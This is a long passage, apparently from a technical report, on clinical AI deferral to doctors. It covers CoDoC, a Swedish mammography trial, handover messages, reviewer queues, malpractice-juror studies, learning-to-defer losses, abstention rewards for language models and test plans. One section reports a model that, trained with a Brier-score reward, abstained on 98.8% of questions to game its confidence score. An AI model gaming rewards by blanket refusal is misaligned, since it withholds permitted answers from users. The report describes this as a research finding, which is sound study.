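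CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives on British breast screening records than the usual two readers with arbitration, while missing cancers at the same rate. It also cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But it relies only on the model's score, so if a patient from outside the local population gets a confident score, CoDoC treats her the same as local patients with that score.

The evaluation also reused opinions that clinicians had given in ordinary practice, before any system deferred a case to them. This simulation uses the model's answer for the cases the model keeps and the clinician's earlier answer for the rest, then counts the errors. It assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions if they knew the model had deferred to them.

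Jabbour and colleagues' results show why this is easy to overlook. For the deferred conditions, a simulation would have predicted 66% accuracy, close to the actual 64%. But it would have predicted 390 missed diagnoses for every 1,000 conditions present, while the clinicians' rate after a deferral implies 460. Overall accuracy was still close to the prediction because a fall in false diagnoses offset most of the extra missed ones.

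Simulations can also overstate how much people benefit from good predictions. In cases where the model was mostly right, its accuracy was 91%, but clinicians who saw its predictions reached only 85% or 86%. Weighted by the number of predictions, overall accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with deferral. A simulation that combined the model's answers in those cases with the clinicians' unaided answers in the rest would have put deferral at 86%.

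### Dividing human attention by AI score

A Swedish trial of breast screening measured what radiologists did with AI in routine practice. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's assessment.

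Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, without increasing false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading workload. The design would produce about that reduction if a tenth of the women got the highest score, since 100 mammograms would then need 110 readings instead of 200.

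The trial is good evidence that a hospital can use an AI score to decide which mammograms justify a second radiologist's time. It is much weaker evidence about deferring cases outside a model's specialty, because the score measured how likely cancer was, not how reliable the software was on that woman's mammogram. An unusual mammogram with a misleadingly low score would have gone to only one radiologist, who would also have seen the low score. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial also didn't test a model answering alone. The higher detection rate may be due as much to the AI's help with reading as to the second reader.

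### What the handover should contain

A useful handover gives the reason for the deferral, because the reason determines what the clinician should do. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, the clinician should disregard the model's score and do a fresh assessment. If a blood count is missing, someone should get it and run the model again. If repeated runs of a diagnostic agent produced different diagnoses, the clinician needs to see them.

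The handover should also list the evidence that is missing and say how urgent the case is. Urgency can't come from the withheld score, so it has to come from something else, such as the vital signs or a nurse's concern. For the pregnant woman, the message might read:

> The sepsis score was withheld because the patient is 34 weeks pregnant and the model was trained on almost no septic obstetric patients. The missing score does not mean she is at low risk. A blood count was sent at 14:10 and has no result yet. Lactate has not been measured. Her pulse is 118, and her blood pressure is 92/54 and falling. The on-call obstetrician should see her by 14:40. If the on-call obstetrician has not accepted the case by 14:25, the senior obstetrician should be paged.

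The sentence about low risk addresses the first misunderstanding that Jabbour and colleagues suspected, although they didn't test a message like this. Naming a recipient matters because when an alert goes to a whole team, each member may think someone else has taken it. A deadline and a second name cover cases where the first doctor is in surgery.

Deciding whether to show the withheld prediction is harder. In the respiratory study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, which supports hiding them, but the researchers had selected predictions that were nearly all wrong. Zhang and colleagues' agent correctly diagnosed 82% of the emergency cases it deferred, so hiding such diagnoses would discard a lot of useful information.

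Whether the clinician should see the model's prediction can depend largely on why the model deferred. If the patient comes from outside the model's local population, the score means little and the hospital should probably hide it. If the patient is from that population but the result was borderline, the clinician could record an opinion before seeing the prediction. This takes longer, but it keeps the model from influencing the clinician's first judgment and still allows the clinician to reconsider.

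### Limited staff time

A hospital can easily defer more cases than its staff can review. COMPOSER rejected roughly a quarter of its hourly prediction windows in intensive care. In a 20-bed unit, that would be about 120 rejections a day, which would take 20 hours to review at ten minutes each. Most would concern patients whom staff had already seen that day. The hospital could instead request one review when the model first rejects a patient's window, and another only if the patient's condition or the reason for rejection changes.

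Delays grow quickly as reviewers get busier. Suppose one doctor handles the deferrals, cases arrive at random and the reviews vary widely in length. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the doctor's time spent on reviews. With ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 10 minutes if the doctor is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80% and 90 minutes at 90%. A hospital that uses nearly all of a reviewer's time will therefore have long waits, which could be dangerous for a patient with sepsis. Urgent cases need to go first, and the reviewer needs some spare time.

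When doctors don't have time to review every case, the hospital should start with those where a review is likely to prevent the most harm. As with deferral, the model's low confidence isn't enough to identify these cases, because the doctor may be just as unsure.

Too many deferrals can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff respond less carefully to alerts because so few of them matter. A doctor who finds the model was right in four out of five deferred cases may start approving its answers without much thought. The human error rate that justified the deferral would then no longer apply. A hospital can reduce this risk by interrupting staff only for urgent cases and putting the others on a list for the next ward round. It should also count how often review changes anything in each category of deferral, because reviews that never change anything take attention from other patients.

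*Radiologist burnout* describes AI's false positives as another source of stress for radiologists, many of whom already worry about lawsuits. In one survey of breast-imaging specialists, just over half said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress.

### Legal exposure

Doctors have some reason to worry about disagreeing with a model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. The main study, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), had more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In a second case,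 about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bettelheim likewise reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they were given the AI's error rates.

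The order of the radiologist's work matters too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, again about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. This is a second reason to have clinicians record an opinion before they open a withheld prediction.

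These experiments measure how people react to a short description, but a real trial would include expert witnesses and cross-examination. In every description, the doctor is wrong and the patient is badly harmed, so the results can't be used to estimate how often disagreeing with a model will lead to a lawsuit.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy. The participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups considered rejecting it less reasonable than accepting it. US adults gave rejection an average rating of 4.74 out of 7 and acceptance 5.45. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it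 received similar ratings. A doctor who overrules a local model's unusual advice may therefore run less risk of liability than one who overrules advice that matches the guideline.

A deferral may not protect the doctor, even though it leaves no recommendation to contradict, because the hospital's computers may still store the withheld score. If the score was high and the doctor found nothing wrong, the patient's lawyer could present it as a warning that the doctor ignored or never received. None of these experiments tested that situation. The hospital would be better able to defend itself if it had also recorded why it withheld the score and how often the model is wrong about similar patients.

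Fear of liability can also change the care that deferred patients receive. Michael Bernstein, who led the Brown study, told Bettelheim that doctors may order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. Doctors may also do this if a deferral makes a case look risky, so the hospital should include those tests in the cost of human review.

The American Medical Association wants to move some of this burden away from doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association called in November for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. Its policy would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an earlier brief in which the association gives physicians,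 developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities.

The hospital may be both the developer of a locally specialized model and the organization that requires its use, so under such a policy it would have few others to blame. Current law can instead protect the developer. In an Alabama case about software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

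## Training a model to defer

A hospital can add a deferral rule to a finished model or make deferral part of the model's training. CoDoC and L2D-Clinical add the rule afterwards and leave the diagnostic model unchanged. Joint training fits the model and the rule together, so the model can be less accurate on cases that the recipient handles well and more accurate on the rest.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained a model to reduce the errors of the whole system, counting the model's errors on the cases it answers and the recipient's errors on the cases it passes on. They called this learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

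They also described an add-on version that sets two thresholds on an already trained model's score and defers when the score falls between them. It is easy to fit, but it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if the doctor would be right about one and wrong about the other.

Joint training requires the recipient's answers on many past cases. A hospital can run a general model over thousands of old records, but it can't ask an obstetrician to reread them all. Training a model to defer to a general model is therefore much easier than training it to defer to a person. Madras and colleagues suggest combining decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. But Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggested that even a doctor's real past decisions may not show how the doctor will do on deferred cases.

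### Deferral as an extra answer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train such a system much like an ordinary classifier. A classifier with *K* possible answers gets one more output, "defer", and software converts the *K* + 1 outputs into shares *q* that add up to 1. For a training case whose right answer is *y*, the loss is:

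loss = −log *q*(*y*) − *r* × log *q*(defer)

Here *r* is 1 if the recipient was right about the case and 0 if not. Training therefore always raises the share of the right answer, and raises the share of "defer" only when the recipient was right. After training, the model chooses the output with the largest share.

Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 70% chance of sepsis, and the recipient diagnoses 90% of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when the shares are 0.7/1.9 (about 37%) for "ill", 0.3/1.9 (about 16%) for "well" and 0.9/1.9 (about 47%) for "defer". The model correctly defers, because the recipient is right more often (90%) than the model's best answer, "ill", would be (70%).

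Mozannar and Sontag proved that this works in general. A model that reaches the lowest possible average loss also makes the fewest possible errors together with its recipient, a property called consistency. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, and it applies only to the population that supplied the training cases. With a less flexible model, this loss can fail to find a perfect division of labor even when one exists, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

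Joint training should also help most when the model is limited. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, with an expert who was very good at one of them. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups, so it should learn only the group the expert is worse at. With the original loss, joint training only matched an add-on rule. It beat the rule by 6.4 percentage points when they changed the loss so that the model no longer learned the right answers to cases the expert got right. The consistency proof does not cover the changed loss, and a model trained with it would be a poor fallback when the expert is unavailable.

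On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, joint training with simulated experts was about 1 percentage point more accurate than the add-on rule. With only 2,000 training images, it was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for the add-on rule. The researchers attribute this to the add-on rule needing two separate networks, one for the answer and one for the expert's accuracy. On offensive tweets, the two approaches did about equally well.

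Wundram and Baumgartner got less favorable results on medical images in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025). They compared five uncertainty thresholds with two learned methods on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned method was trained jointly, and the other added a second network to a finished group of models.

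If a model defers the right images, its accuracy on the others should rise as it defers more. With the two learned methods, accuracy rose at first, but deferral got worse once one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. The added network had learned a shortcut of deferring mostly glaucoma images, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Three of the five uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more. Changing a learned method's deferral rate also meant retraining it with a new cost setting, and small changes in that setting had large effects. A hospital can change an uncertainty method's threshold without retraining, although some thresholds also caused sudden jumps.

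These are reasons for a hospital with a good local model to start with an add-on rule. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes one that uses copies of the model saved during training. The system rejects a case if the late copies disagree too much with the final model about it.

### Getting a usable probability

To compare costs, a hospital needs the recipient's chance of being right. In theory, it can calculate this from the "defer" share, *q*(defer), as *q*(defer)/(1 − *q*(defer)). With the 47% above, this gives 90%. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that training doesn't guarantee that the share stays below one half. A share of 60% would give an impossible probability of 150%.

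In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, 39.4% of the images had estimates of the expert's accuracy above 100%. The decision to defer can still be right when this happens, but the estimate is useless for comparing costs. Capping the estimates at 100% left an average gap of 7.6 percentage points from the expert's true accuracy. The paper's own loss, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question, reduced the gap to 3.0 points.

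*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the loss being symmetric, meaning it treats "defer" the same way as a diagnosis. The paper proposed an asymmetric loss whose estimates stay between 0 and 100%.

Having several possible recipients, such as a general model, an obstetrician and an intensive-care doctor, creates more problems. The obvious extension adds one "defer" output for each recipient, and one term to the loss for each recipient who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that if six of eight recipients are right about a case, that case counts seven times as much in training as it would for an ordinary classifier. Cases that most recipients get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates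 on the cases where the choice of recipient matters least.

An earlier correction rewards only the highest-scoring recipient among those who were right, which lowers the scores of the others who were right. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the corrected method never chose the specialist when the specialist and another recipient were both right.

Montreuil and colleagues use one part of the network to estimate probabilities for the *K* answers and another to estimate, separately for each recipient, the probability that it is right. With 32 largely redundant simulated experts on CIFAR-10, this system was 91.9% accurate, compared with 90.8% for a classifier that never deferred and 78.3% for the asymmetric loss. The gain was smaller when the recipients were five other models that classified forest types: accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 92.9%. Choosing a correct model whenever there was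 one would have been 9.8 points more accurate than the best single model, so the system missed most of the possible benefit.

This design makes joint training resemble an add-on rule again, because it estimates the accuracy of the model and of each recipient separately and then compares the estimates. A hospital could keep its local model and train only the part that predicts the recipients' accuracy. In a test with real human annotators, Montreuil and colleagues similarly froze a finished network and trained only the final part. Their method was still the most accurate of those they compared.

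### Rewards for abstaining

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", and its developers can reward it for doing so during reinforcement learning. If they want it to answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, they can use these rewards:

- a right answer earns 1
- abstaining earns 0
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*)

An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one that is 95% likely would gain half a point.

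Several methods instead give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards set the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, however hard the questions are. That threshold is far too low for most diagnoses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies such rewards to medical exam questions, but makes the reward for abstaining adjustable. If abstaining earned 0.8, the threshold would be 90%.

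In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can abstain partway through its reasoning and hand the question to a fallback. The reward for abstaining represents the fallback's value. Because this reward is the same for every question, the method, like Chow's rule, doesn't account for the fallback being more reliable on some questions than others.

These rewards give a model a reason to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but it may not learn to recognize when that is. Training usually samples a group of several responses to a question and reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others. On hard questions, an untrained model may produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so training reinforces the abstentions. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominated early training with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards, and pushed the model into abstaining before it had found the right answers.

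Rewarding a model for accurate confidence can make it abstain on almost every question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards of this kind. Before training, the model abstained on 3% of questions. Training with the Brier score, a common reward, raised this to 98.8%, probably because a model can get a perfect confidence score by not answering and reporting 0% confidence. Training with another reward lowered it to 0.6%.

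*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) therefore argues against letting the model choose to abstain during training. Its remedy is similar to a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, which rewards correct answers and also scores the model's stated confidence. Correctness must count more than the confidence score. The hospital can then apply its own threshold to the stated confidence.

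Developers can also train a model to defer with examples instead of rewards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one such method, R-Tuning, in which each training example contains the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the original model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. Because these examples also teach the model the right answers, any improvement may come from added knowledge instead of better judgment about when to abstain.

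### Training the model or checking its answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with add-ons, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, and TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions. For the simplest add-on, the researchers asked the unchanged model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the resulting probability on 500 other questions. They also trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, labeled right or wrong.

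The results are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The simple add-on released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On average, none of the four reinforcement-learning recipes did as well as the simple add-on, and results varied a lot between repeated runs. The comparison is uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement-learning run from 504. But the three selector runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

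Part of the difficulty may be the opposite of collapse. Terven and colleagues scaled their rewards so that a right answer earned 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold. If the model answers in every sampled response to a question, the rewards differ by the same amount at a threshold of 60% as at 90%. The model can therefore learn how heavily mistakes are penalized only from questions on which it sometimes abstains.

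The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. With a threshold of 85%, at most 15% of its released answers should have been wrong. The error rate was 11.3% on TriviaQA but 33.8% on NQ-Open, even though the selector released answers to only 4.3% of the NQ-Open questions. It therefore scored worse on NQ-Open than a system that always abstained. Some answers marked wrong were valid but worded differently from the reference. After the researchers checked a sample by hand, the overall NQ-Open score was still slightly negative, though too close to zero to rule out a small benefit.

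### CURA

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a clinical model to better estimate its own uncertainty. It first tunes small language models on notes from the Boston hospital to predict five outcomes, such as death within a week of discharge. It then freezes the language models and trains a set of small classifiers on top, adding two terms to the usual loss.

One term compares the model's uncertainty with its error on each patient:

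individual loss = −(1 − *a*) × log *u* − *a* × log(1 − *u*)

Here *a* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and *u* is its uncertainty, which is 0 for a risk of 0% or 100% and 1 for a risk of 50%. When a patient dies, the loss is about 0.7 if the model predicted a 10% risk of death and about 2.5 if it predicted 1%. The other term pulls the predicted risk towards the death rate among training patients with similar notes, and the pull is stronger when their outcomes were mixed.

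In predicting death within a week, CURA raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.892 and lowered the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015. It also reduced false reassurance, meaning confident low-risk predictions for patients who went on to die, and had the lowest rate of this error on four of the five tasks.

These results are less impressive as evidence of calibration. Only 0.88% of the patients died within a week, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.88% would have a Brier score of about 0.009, better than CURA's. Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to rare outcomes in training, which tends to inflate predicted risks. They did not compare CURA with a simple recalibration, which might have removed much of the error. The ranking of patients by uncertainty is still useful for choosing which ones a doctor should review.

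All the data came from one hospital, so the study can't show whether the improvement carries over to another. Miller writes in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* that the team plans to extend CURA to broader populations. CURA has no special protection for patients outside the study population. If a pregnant woman's notes resemble those of patients who nearly all survived, the training favors a confident low-risk prediction for her too.

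### Learning from few outside cases

All these methods need examples of cases where the model should defer, but a hospital's own data contain few of them. The Mass General Brigham test data had one obstetric patient with sepsis, and a model cannot learn much from one example, whatever loss function is used.

A hospital can train a deferral rule on the local model's errors on unfamiliar patients by holding out one ward or site at a time. It trains a copy of the model without that ward's patients, runs the copy on them, and records its errors. It repeats this for every ward and trains the rule on the combined errors. This should work better than using the model's errors on its own training patients, where it makes too few mistakes. But holding out the obstetric ward would still provide at most one missed case of sepsis, so the rule could learn much more about false alarms there than about missed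 cases.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues left out whole hospitals to test their predictions of antibiotic resistance, though not to train a deferral rule. They also tried GroupDRO, a training method that puts more weight on the groups a model predicts worst, and treated each hospital as a group. They kept held-out results for only one of the four centers, and they had also used results from that center to choose among their pooled models, so it was no longer a fully independent test. A hospital will have the same problem if it uses all its sites to develop a deferral rule, so it should keep one site aside until the end.

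Removing evidence is another way to create difficult cases. The hospital can take complete charts, delete the blood count, and see when the model's answer becomes wrong. It can then train the model to defer those charts to someone who can draw blood. This seems worth doing, because token probability gave little warning of missing evidence in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But random deletion doesn't reproduce the reasons data go missing in practice. A blood count may be missing because the patient has just arrived or because nobody thought she was ill enough to need one.

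Artificially degraded images can also be a poor substitute for a real change, such as a new camera. Wundram and Baumgartner added noise and blur to their retinal photographs. Learned deferral did worse on these images than the better uncertainty methods, and with noise, the added network consistently deferred images that it would have classified correctly. When they switched to photographs from a camera that had supplied no training images, none of the models classified glaucoma well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile, including those that had deferred well on blurred images.

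The remaining option is to train on real data from outside the home domain, such as public records from other hospitals. Terven and colleagues note that Kamath and colleagues' error predictor for question answering benefited from training on known examples from outside its home domain. Terven and colleagues trained their own selector only on TriviaQA questions before testing it on NQ-Open, which may be one reason it transferred badly.

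However, the hospital should train the rule to predict the model's errors rather than to recognize foreign records. Ulmer and colleagues found that a model can predict well on foreign records, and a rule that deferred on all of them would discard those good predictions. Foreign data also cover only some of the ways patients can differ, so a rule trained on records from another city may not help with pregnant patients.

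### Recipients who differ or change

A deferral rule trained on one doctor's answers may work poorly for another, and few hospitals can get thousands of labeled answers from each doctor. To address this, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on 5,000 images to predict when human annotators would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the missing labels for 50,000 other images. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for an add-on rule.

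*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) extended the idea to new experts. Its system takes a few of an expert's past answers, along with the correct ones, and summarizes them as a list of numbers, which it uses to predict whether the expert will be right about a new image. During training, these predictions replace most of the missing expert labels. The system can adapt its deferrals to a new expert using only a few of that expert's past answers, without retraining.

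With enough labels, systems trained this way came close to those trained on every expert's real answers. The hardest setting had only 20 labeled answers per expert. But the experts were artificial, and each was always right about 8 of 10 categories and always wrong about the other two, so two examples from each category are enough to identify such an expert. A real doctor's strengths are less clear-cut. If a doctor gets 16 of 20 cases right, the 95% interval for the doctor's true accuracy is roughly 58% to 92%, which is too wide for many of the decisions in the cost rule.

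The same expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues added a memory to the deferral rule so that it accounts for the time and whether the expert was right about recent cases. The system then defers less when it predicts that the expert is tired.

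They tested it on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a system that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

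Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. Without feedback on the expert's recent answers, accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the reported cases. In a hospital, it could also take days to learn whether a doctor was right about a patient with suspected sepsis.

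The system receives feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't detect when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring an occasional case to her. They also warn that employers could use records of an expert's accuracy to monitor staff, and recommend using those records only for deferral.

A general model can also change when its developer replaces it with a new version. Such a change has no daily pattern to learn, but the hospital can test the new version on a fixed set of old cases before deferring anything to it, which it can't do with a tired doctor.

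## Testing whether a model defers when it should

However a hospital builds its deferral rule, it has to test the rule on patients unlike the ones used to build it. It also has to test the rule on ordinary patients, because a model that defers on every patient would make no mistakes of its own.

### The error–coverage curve

Raising a model's confidence threshold lowers its coverage and should lower its selective error. Plotting selective error against coverage at every threshold gives the error–coverage curve. The curve is flat if confidence is uninformative. If confidence is informative, the curve starts near zero, where the model answers only the cases where its confidence is highest, and rises to the model's ordinary error rate at 100% coverage.

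Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average selective error over all coverages. Very different models can have nearly the same area. Suppose one model is wrong on 30% of patients, and those are the 30% it is least confident about. A second model is wrong on only 5%, but its confidence doesn't predict which ones. Both areas are about 0.05. A hospital with enough doctors to review 30% of cases should choose the first model, which makes no errors on the rest, while a hospital with no reviewers should choose the second.

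A variant called the excess area subtracts the best area that any model with the same error rate could achieve, so it measures only how well confidence ranks the cases. It is 0 for the first model and about 0.049 for the second, even though the second makes a sixth as many errors.

The area also depends heavily on a few very confident answers. In a test with 1,000 patients, an error on the most confident answer adds about 7,500 times as much to the area as an error on the least confident one. Confident errors matter more, but one wrongly coded record among the most confident answers could decide which model looks better.

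A more practical measure is coverage at a chosen error rate, such as the share of patients for whom a model can give an answer with at most 2% error. This figure will look better than it should if testers choose the threshold on the same cases they report. Like the area, it doesn't account for who handles the deferred cases or how much harm each error does.

The biggest problem is that these measures let the threshold vary, while a hospital normally uses one fixed threshold. Suppose a model answers for 80% of patients at its home hospital and gets 2% of those answers wrong. At another hospital, with the same threshold, it answers for 75% and gets 15% wrong. For every 1,000 patients, it now defers only 50 more, 250 instead of 200, although its errors have risen sevenfold, from 16 to about 112. Even if it could identify its own errors perfectly, it would have to defer another 100 or so of those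 1,000 patients to get back to a 2% error rate.

The second hospital can find out what went wrong by redrawing the curve with its own patients' outcomes. For example, if selective error still drops to 2% at 50% coverage, the model's confidence still ranks patients usefully, and a stricter threshold will solve the problem, but the model will defer much more often. If the error stays near 15% at every coverage level, no threshold will help, and the model shouldn't answer at that hospital.

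### A test plan

A hospital should therefore fix the threshold first and then run the model on several sets of cases:

| Test cases | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A hospital or ward left out of training | Keep selective error near the home level, even if coverage falls |
| A patient group left out of training, such as pregnant women | The same, with results reported separately for the group |
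| Home patients with a decisive result deleted | Defer to someone who can obtain the result |
| Home patients with a decisive result replaced by a normal or contradictory one | Defer, unless the remaining evidence settles the matter |
| Patients with a condition that is not among the model's answers | Defer instead of choosing the nearest available answer |
| Cases where the local protocol conflicts with national guidance or contains a planted error | Refer the conflict to a person |
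| Ordinary home patients with complete charts | Answer |

To choose which results to delete, the testers can first find out which ones matter by deleting one type at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy. Deleting an unimportant result is a useful control, because a model that defers after any deletion is probably reacting to gaps in the chart rather than to the lost evidence.

The test set should include ordinary and unusual patients in realistic proportions. If half the test cases are unusual but only 5% of real patients are, the overall deferral rate in the test will greatly overestimate the staff's future workload.

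Each set needs enough answered cases. If a model answers for 30 patients in a group and gets them all right, its true error rate in that group could still be almost 10%. With 300 patients and no errors, the upper limit on that rate is about 1%.

The hospital also needs to know whether deferred patients get the right answer:

system error = coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × recipient's error on deferred cases

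If the recipient is wrong on 10% of deferred cases, the system error in the earlier example is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6% at the home hospital. At the second hospital, it is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 10% = 13.75%. Even a perfect recipient would reduce that only to 11.25%, because the model makes most of the errors on cases it doesn't defer.

The hospital has to measure the recipient's error rate among people who know the model has deferred to them, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment behaved differently after a deferral. It should then compare the system with three simpler alternatives: the model answering everything, the recipient answering everything, and the model deferring the same number of cases at random. If random deferral does as well, the deferral rule isn't selecting the right patients.

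### Exam questions with a way out

Most published tests of abstention use exam questions, which are easy to alter. Machcha and colleagues used four versions of questions from two medical collections, MedQA and AMBOSS: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed details needed to reach the answer, and one with both changes.

The researchers measured uncertainty by the number of answers in a conformal set, which is meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain generally made these sets larger, and by much more than removing the details did. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed how often they abstained.

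The researchers also asked human annotators to judge questions that lacked details and included an option to abstain. The annotators thought abstaining was right for 77.55% of the questions. The model abstained on 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of all its abstentions were justified. The researchers concluded that it rarely abstained unnecessarily, but random abstentions would have been justified about 78% of the time, so the model did no better than chance. The percentages would fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them justified. That is too few to say much about the model's judgment, though it clearly abstained far too seldom.

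*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the problem harder by replacing the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", each of which lets a model avoid choosing a wrong answer. It tested 17 models on MedQA, another exam collection called MedMCQA, and difficult real cases published by the *JAMA* journals.

The wording of the deferral option made a large difference to how often GPT-5.2 chose it. When the other three options were all wrong, the model chose "None of the above" in just over half of the *JAMA* cases, but "I don't know" in only 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. Picking at random among the four options would have given 25%. A hospital that phrases deferral as a request for help may therefore get fewer deferrals than one that lets the model reject the available answers.

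In another experiment, models could choose "None of the above" if they had ruled out every answer, or "I don't know" if they were unsure. On average, the 17 models chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the collection, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. Random choice among the five options would have been wrong 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in less than 1% of cases.

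The paper's abstract states that simply including "I don't know" as an option increases wrong choices, but in the detailed results, some models made more wrong choices with the option and others made fewer. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong choices rose by 3% on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2% on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by 6% on the *JAMA* cases and rose by 7% on MedQA. It is safer to conclude that adding the option has unpredictable effects.

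That still seems to conflict with Machcha and colleagues, who recommend offering an explicit option to abstain. Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams compared. Machcha and colleagues started with questions that gave models no way to decline to answer, so the abstention rate could only rise. In the experiment where "I don't know" sometimes backfired, the models could already decline by choosing "None of the above", and "I don't know" gave them a second way to do so.

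The teams also used different measures: the size of the conformal set and the model's final choice. A conformal set can grow because the model gives some probability to the new option, even if its final choice is still a wrong answer. Adding an option also raises the set's maximum size. So a model can become more uncertain, as measured by set size, without making safer choices. A hospital should judge an abstention option by the model's final choices, and test the exact wording it plans to use.

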